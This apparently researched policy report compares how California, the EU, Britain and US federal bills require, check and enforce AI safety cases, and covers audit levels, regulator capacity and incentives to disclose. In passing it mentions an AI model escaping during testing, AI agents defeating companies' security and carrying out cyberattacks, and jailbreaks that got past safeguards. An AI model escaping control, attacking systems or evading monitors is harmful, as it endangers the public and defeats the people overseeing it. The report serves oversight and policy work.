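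Under SB 53, a company that trains the largest models and earns more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single event could kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and passages that would endanger security, but must keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

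The California Legislature's *SB 53* gives the state some information that the public does not receive. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The bill exempts these reports and summaries from the state's public records law. It also protects whistleblowers and gives the public a way to report incidents, according to the Governor's 2025 summary.

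*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and lawmakers who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 tries to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies know the most about the technology, so they choose the safeguards and disclose why they think those are enough, and the government checks what they say and writes better rules later. (Some contributors have since changed jobs. Tino Cuéllar and Dean Ball are now at Anthropic and OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California office that receives the incident reports.)

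SB 53 is weaker on outside checks. It gives the state no right to test a model and does not require an outside auditor to read a developer's framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A developer that finds its framework too strict can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Carnegie report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models.

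Still, the biggest companies must now publish their frameworks and follow them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the law only requires companies to publish a plan and a summary. Barrett's team could critique DeepMind's scheming case in detail because DeepMind had published the whole argument, which SB 53 doesn't require.

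New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's original text would also have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign on the understanding that legislators would replace much of the text with language close to California's, and the final version left out the ban.

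How a law defines an incident largely determines what the state learns. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. Vague definitions are also a problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count.

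### Confidential reports to the European Union

The EU's AI Act binds every company that sells a general-purpose AI model in Europe and adds duties for the most powerful models. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

A company that has signed the safety chapter must send a report on each covered model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The report is probably the closest thing to a safety case that any AI law or official code now requires. In it, the developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much safety margin remains, and under what conditions the justification would no longer hold, which resemble the assumptions in a safety case. Independent evaluators must normally test the model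 as well, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The office doesn't approve the report, so a developer that hears nothing may go ahead. Britain's nuclear regulator made EDF redo its predictions before the reactor could restart, whereas the AI Office would usually ask its questions when people are already using the model.

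The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover companies that refused to sign the Code. Those companies must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

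The European public sees much less than the regulator. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, and they may leave out sensitive material. Scientists in Europe who want to criticise a developer's reasoning may learn more from the documents that California's SB 53 requires it to publish.

### The gaps that British MPs found

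Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced model testers in any government, but it has no legal right to test models and depends on developers to cooperate. On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law.

The committee notes that British law provides no right of access to models, does not require developers to provide evidence of safety before release, and gives the government no power to restrict or halt a model. Closing the last two gaps would change how safety cases work in Britain. The committee also wants independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal deployment, and stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

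The committee argues that voluntary cooperation fails when a developer does not hand over its model before release, does not disclose an incident, or does not act when it disagrees with the institute's assessment of a model. A power to block matters most in the last case. The committee thinks decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

A British veto would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. Britain could block sales of these models at home but not their development abroad. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Governments usually answer committee reports within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January.

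### Private auditors with a state licence

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and integrity. SB 813 provides for the standards the auditors will apply.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in July. A seven-member commission would include two people from business, an academic expert on AI safety, a representative of workers, the attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board. It would write a minimum standard for judging whether a system complies with state law and an advanced standard for systems that do substantially better than the law requires. Auditors capable of applying the advanced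 standard could become "independent verification organisations". The commission would have to publish its standards and review them every year.

The accountancy board's seat suggests that legislators had the accounting profession in mind as a model. Accountants work for private firms, but the state licenses them and can take the licence away. Many companies must have their accounts audited, but neither new law requires a frontier developer to hire an AI auditor. Under the July text of SB 813, a company would not become liable merely for falling short of a standard, and the state would not endorse any system that met one. California has therefore begun to organise the supply of AI auditors without yet creating much demand for them.

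Newsom issued another order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), on September 18. It cites both attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and cases of AI agents defeating companies' security measures. He told agencies to speed up work on both new laws and asked four outside experts to help work out what else the state needed.

#### The November recommendations

The result, which came out on November 18, would move California's system from voluntary auditing to something much closer to regulation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it.

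Under the plan described in Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state would write baseline safety standards for developers, which currently write their own. Wiblin hosts a podcast on AI risk and is campaigning for the plan, but he explains in detail how it would work. Licensed auditors with full access to staff and information would check each large developer throughout training, development and deployment, and the state would receive their unredacted findings. The company would have to prove that it complied. If it couldn't, a court could bar it from developing any more models until it did.

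That would fix one of METR's problems at Anthropic, where an assessor could see how far a public report fell short but could not publish the estimates that showed it. A state official would at least see those estimates, though the public still might not.

The experts also worried about who picks the auditor. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a METR employee told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. The recommendations ask the state to consider assigning auditors to companies itself. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked the technical skill.

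Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report any loss of control whether or not it hurt anyone.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, officials could use the emergency shutdown power only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once it had passed. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. Afterwards the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate what happened and update its guidance.

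This power is narrower than the one Britain's nuclear regulator used at Hunterston, where it could keep a reactor off because EDF's argument was incomplete. To order a shutdown, a Californian official would need evidence that a model was dangerous, not just a weak safety case. Auditors and, eventually, a court would deal with weaknesses in the argument.

The state could also limit how much of a company's computing power goes to AI systems that do AI research. Companies would report those figures every quarter.

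None of this is law. Newsom's term ends in early January. His staff have already drafted bills, and he wants the legislature, which returns on December 7, to pass them within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to continue. His statement welcoming the recommendations covered standards, auditors, incident reports and shutdowns, but not the limit on automated research, as Wiblin noticed.

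The start date depends on how the legislature passes the law. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency law takes effect the day the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats hold that many seats, though they would have very few votes to spare for the strictest provisions. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Companies could then sue, most likely over free speech, California's power to regulate outside its borders, or the fairness of the shutdown procedure.

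### The bills in Congress

Federal proposals have changed a lot in six months. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft of that act would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models and obtain a form of outside audit. The draft would also have overridden state rules for three years, and a commission of House Democrats opposed it within hours.

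In July two of the people behind that draft, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

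The July bill would still have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, also points out that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report a danger to the under secretary confidentially but would have no protection against being fired for doing so.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one, and would require broader incident reporting from developers and new audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

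#### Two stronger bills in one week

Two more ambitious proposals came out in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared both with Trahan's revised bill in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

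The Acts differ on who does the testing. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and wanted the law to require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would place government employees inside the companies to test models before the developer uses them internally or releases them.

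The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor would mostly check whether a company followed its own framework. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards written by the government.

Of the three, only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing confidential review. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

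If an overworked regulator doesn't respond, a model stays off the market when its developer needs approval, but can be released when an official has to step in to block it. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology critiqued a proposed federal framework with an even weaker rule. CAISI, as the government's testing centre was then called, would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. The institute concluded that this check would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

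The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. The testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Most of the bill's duties would not begin for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She is the only Republican whose name is on any of the three current texts.

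A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns only shutdown and would not require anyone to write or review a safety argument. The bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in January.

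#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has several times changed its position on whether the government should be able to block AI models. In 2024 it favoured developing outside testing gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes both positions and a framework Anthropic published in June.

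That framework would make a version of METR's work compulsory. Each large developer would have six months from the law's passage to start working with an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the company and use its most capable models. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the analysis, whether the redactions were appropriate, and where the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. The company generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator wrote, except to protect confidential information.

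By early November Anthropic had sent members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes its narrow blocking power. The government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could try to halt the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of this kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

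The draft would require the government to explain its evidence to a judge, a check outside the executive branch that the June export control letter to Anthropic lacked. It would also put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer. A model with a badly flawed safety argument could therefore remain on sale because nobody could show that a catastrophe was near. Anthropic had obvious reasons to want both the judge and this burden of proof after the government took its model off the market. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

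On November 30, Amodei went further with an outline for legislation that included risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with employee-like access inside companies. He also floated a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes critics who think this is too little, including a congressman who wants to ban superintelligence outright.

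Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take the votes of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The Associated Press reported that, as of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

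### The designs side by side

| Law or proposal | Who writes the safety argument | Who checks it | What the public sees | Who can block the model | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No required outside checker; the attorney general can sue | A framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Nobody | January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | The European Commission, once the model is on the market | Commission enforcement began in August 2026 |
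| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it chooses to have an audit | Auditors on a state register | The state's audit standards | Nobody | Standards commission due by July 2027 in the July text; Newsom wants it sooner |
| California's November recommendations | The developer, which must prove that it meets state standards | Auditors with a state licence | Whatever a state transparency standard requires | The state in an emergency; a court if the developer can't prove compliance | Not yet law |
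| MONITOR Act | The developer, to obtain approval | Independent organisations | Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to publish | The federal government, by withholding approval | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer, in a required safety framework | Government evaluators inside the company | More than now, according to its sponsors | The Commerce Secretary | Mostly 18 months after passage |
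| Revised FRONTIER Act | The developer, in a safety framework | Independent organisations with a federal licence | Disclosures, including on AI that helps to build AI | The federal government | Main rules within 180 days of passage in the July version |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Safety plans and reports on new models | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Evaluators within six months of passage in the June framework |

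In every row, the developer writes the safety argument. The proposals differ mainly in who reads it and what readers can do if they find a flaw.

### Two incidents from 2026 under the proposed rules

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June is a useful test of the powers to block. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, Anthropic would have needed approval before launch, and it might well have got it. Federal testers had already helped to attack the model's safeguards by then. Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards only after the public had access, so the regulator would have needed the power to revoke its approval and a rule for when a new finding justified doing so.

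California's proposed power would have let officials stop the model at once if they had compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe and no milder remedy was enough. Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, which suggests that a milder remedy existed. Under Anthropic's own draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass created a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have cited its tests showing that much weaker models could write the same code, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale.

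Rules that apply at public release begin too late to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. The SAFE AI Act's testing comes earlier, before internal deployment, but the model was still being evaluated when it got out. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the bill as written might not have applied to the event that prompted its sponsors to introduce it.

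California's recommendations fit this case better, because auditors would be present during training and the company would have to report any loss of control within 48 hours. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would make a claim like that easier to bring, including for the company the model attacked, and would apply even if every evaluator had missed the danger.

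## Who has the expertise and access to judge a safety case

All of these laws and bills assume that somebody can find the flaws in a developer's safety argument. That person has to know how AI models fail and have access to the model, the test data and the company's records. Few people outside the developers have both the knowledge and the access. An academic may understand the field but can read only what the developer publishes, while an official may have the legal power to demand every document but no colleague who can interpret them.

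Even well-connected expert testers can lack the access they need to judge whether a model is safe. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. In six hours its testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out.

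### Budgets and staff

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press put that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* added half of a two-year $10 million loan to CAISI's funding for the year and put the British budget at almost six times the total. It also reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

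The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISSI probably employs dozens of people, since its $10 million budget would pay for only about 33 specialists if each cost $300,000 a year, with nothing left for computing. A House committee has approved a bill that would raise the budget to $20 million, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that testers are hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

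Frontier developers do not publish comparable figures for their safety teams. One old estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in 2024 that departures had cut the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of future human-level AI from about 30 to about 16. The developers' main advantage, more than headcount, is that their staff know how they trained the model, can rerun a test the next day, and can ask the colleague who made a decision why they made it.

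Transformer reports that people widely consider CAISSI's staff, who include former OpenAI alignment lead Paul Christiano, some of the best technical talent in Washington. Yet OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISSI. CAISSI may have found some that nobody disclosed, since in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

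Even with more money, reviewers' tests can quickly become outdated. The British institute spent five months building a simulated company network, its hardest hacking test so far, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time. A reviewer who uses a test like this to show that a model lacks an ability may have to replace it before the next safety case arrives.

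### Ten outsiders against one team

A larger number of reviewers can make up for more limited access. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety case contains one serious flaw. A regulator's team with full access has a 0.6 probability of finding it. Ten outside scientists read a redacted version, and each has a 0.1 probability of finding it. If they work independently, the probability that at least one of them finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, slightly higher than for the regulator's team.

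That result depends on the outsiders making different mistakes. People who trained in the same field and read the same papers tend to overlook the same things. Suppose their shared methods can reveal only half of all flaws, and each outsider finds a flaw in that half with probability 0.2. Each one still finds one flaw in ten on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten finds a randomly chosen flaw falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 0.45. If all ten think exactly alike, they do no better than one person.

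When the flaw lies in a redacted passage, extra outsiders don't help at all.

| Situation | Ten outsiders | Examining team | At least one of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' mistakes are independent | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Outsiders' methods can reveal only half of all flaws | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Outsiders all think alike | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| The flaw is in a redacted passage | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

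(The last column assumes that the team's mistakes are unrelated to the outsiders'.)

Reviewers have missed errors both because they lacked the right expertise and because they lacked access to the evidence. For years, every cryptographer who attacked the idea behind SIKE missed the theorem that eventually broke it, so more cryptographers with the same expertise might not have helped. Outside readers, however many there were, could not have found Anthropic's mistake about how it had trained Claude Opus 4, because the evidence was in the company's private records.

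Ten careful readers is also an optimistic assumption, since Barrett's team spent about four person-months on DeepMind's case. With three readers, the chance of finding the flaw drops to 0.27 even if their mistakes are independent. Still, the last column shows why a regulator with a good team of its own would want outsiders to read the case too. At best, outside readers cut the chance of missing the flaw from 0.40 to 0.14.

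### Assessors with inside access

Third-party assessors can read what redactions hide from the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone can't justify trust in the most advanced developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to read the private material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain if companies hired more auditors.

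The paper's most useful contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of the model and see some private documents about it | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
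| 2, moderate | Months; sees parts of the model's internals, unredacted safety cases and samples of logs, and interviews staff | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine any decision | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
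| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. Level 4 is meant to provide the confidence that countries need when verifying an arms control treaty. Levels 3 and 4 do not exist yet, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

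Larch, the invented company, based its safety case partly on finding no escape attempts in three months of logs. A level 1 auditor would mostly take Larch's word for that. A level 2 auditor would read a sample of the logs, and a level 3 auditor would have continuous access to them. A level 4 auditor would also have evidence that nobody had altered them.

On this scale, METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report had less access than level 1 requires, because the reviewers did not test a model. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff were closer to level 2. The six METR employees who now have access like that of Anthropic's own risk staff may see more than level 2 requires, but level 3 also requires the authority to examine anything and several accredited auditors over many years.

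An audit at level 2 costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for ten a year at most. This helps explain why so many of the American bills rely on private assessors.

Assessors can also give outsiders information for judging a developer's claims. In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has no inside access, disputed the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He acknowledged that the estimate concerned a somewhat different internal model. Without it, he would have had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account.

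### Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX

Legal access is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know what to ask about. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design and can demand the technical documents. It has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA left most of the detailed work to Boeing.

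The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. During flight testing Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still contained the smaller figure. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

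Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had changed MCAS, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

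An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

Delegation was not unreasonable, because no regulator could check every part of an airliner. But the FAA decided which systems to examine closely based partly on Boeing's descriptions of them. Once the description of MCAS was out of date, the people who might have asked harder questions had no reason to.

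AI regulators would depend on developers even more. Aviation regulators can draw on detailed published standards and a century of accident investigations, but much of what a government knows about a new frontier model comes from the company that trained it. For example, CAISI's answers about GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI's own experts.

Regulators can reduce this dependence by producing some of the evidence themselves, as ONR's advisers did at Hunterston. Brundage and colleagues propose that level 2 auditors repeat a sample of a company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. Routine checks of this kind would help catch a developer that strengthens a model or loosens its safeguards after writing the safety case, a change comparable to Boeing's change to MCAS.

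### AI models as reviewers

Regulators with too few specialists may hope that AI models can do some of the reviewing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill: whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

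The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's choice 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would do so 77% of the time, based on comparing each choice with scores from other researchers who had rated the same proposals without discussing them with the first. With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly better than guessing, although it probably trails the humans.

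Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored close to chance on this test.

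The experts were not very consistent either. Before their discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Afterwards, agreement reached 68% on judgments where a researcher was strongly confident, but it did not rise overall. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the humans spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. A regulator should therefore be cautious about relying on any expert's quick opinion of a safety case.

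These results give little evidence about whether a model could review a safety case. Researchers choosing between proposals are predicting which project will prove worthwhile, and reasonable experts differ about that. A safety reviewer looks for defeaters, which other people can often check once someone has pointed them out. In the Larch example, the company had treated two linked failures as independent. A model that noticed this would save the reviewer time even if it had poor taste in research, because an engineer could confirm the error in minutes. None of the 92 pairs tests whether a model can spot such an error or notice that a developer has left out an important hazard.

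*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the task of judging a safety case. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. It tests whether a model can recognise a weak method before anyone spends money on the experiment. But it still measures agreement with reviewers, and a regulator would need to know whether the model can find the particular step that fails.

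AI models are already strong at attacking computer systems, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed on the British institute's simulated network. For now, AI may be more useful for attacking the safeguards that a safety case relies on than for judging its argument. A successful attack is also easier to verify than an opinion. For example, a regulator could have a model attack Larch's network barrier and have people consider whether the barrier and the monitoring software might fail together.

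Using many AI reviewers would not eliminate shared mistakes. Ten copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, much like ten outsiders who think alike, and if the developer under review built that model, the copies may miss the same problems as the developer. Using models from several competing companies would reduce the risk, though perhaps not by much, because those companies train their models on much of the same text.

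## What each arrangement encourages developers to find and reveal

Even a skilled reviewer with full access can examine only what the developer has found and recorded. The developer chooses most of the tests, and the way its safety case is judged affects what it could lose by running a test that might go badly.

### Why a silent firm may not look guilty

Economists have argued that firms will reveal even unflattering information without being legally required to. Suppose four developers have each measured the yearly chance that their model causes a serious accident, and the results are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 1,000. Each can prove its figure, and customers know that every developer has one. If all four keep quiet, customers assume the average, 2.5. The developers at 1 and 2 therefore do better by publishing. Customers then know that the remaining two average 3.5, so the developer at 3 publishes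 as well. Customers can then infer that the one still silent is at 4.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Milgrom's version, in *Good News and Bad News*, covers a regulated firm facing a regulator as well as a salesman facing a buyer. It assumes that the firm may withhold data but can't misreport it, that disclosure costs nothing, and that the regulator can tell when something is missing. The regulator should then assume that any withheld data is very bad news. A firm that expects this does best to reveal everything.

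Real people are less suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to show it to another. Informed players showed good news and hid bad news, and many uninformed players were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety cases get very little feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer left out.

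The argument also assumes that everyone knows the firm has the information. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that must pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm got a bad result or never ran a test. They see silence as a bad sign, but don't penalize it enough to make firms disclose bad results.

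A law requiring firms to publish whatever they find would give them less reason to test, because they couldn't keep bad results quiet. All results would be public, but there would be fewer tests. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability either by disclosing or by never acquiring the information. Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal that developers disclose major capabilities when they first observe them has this weakness.

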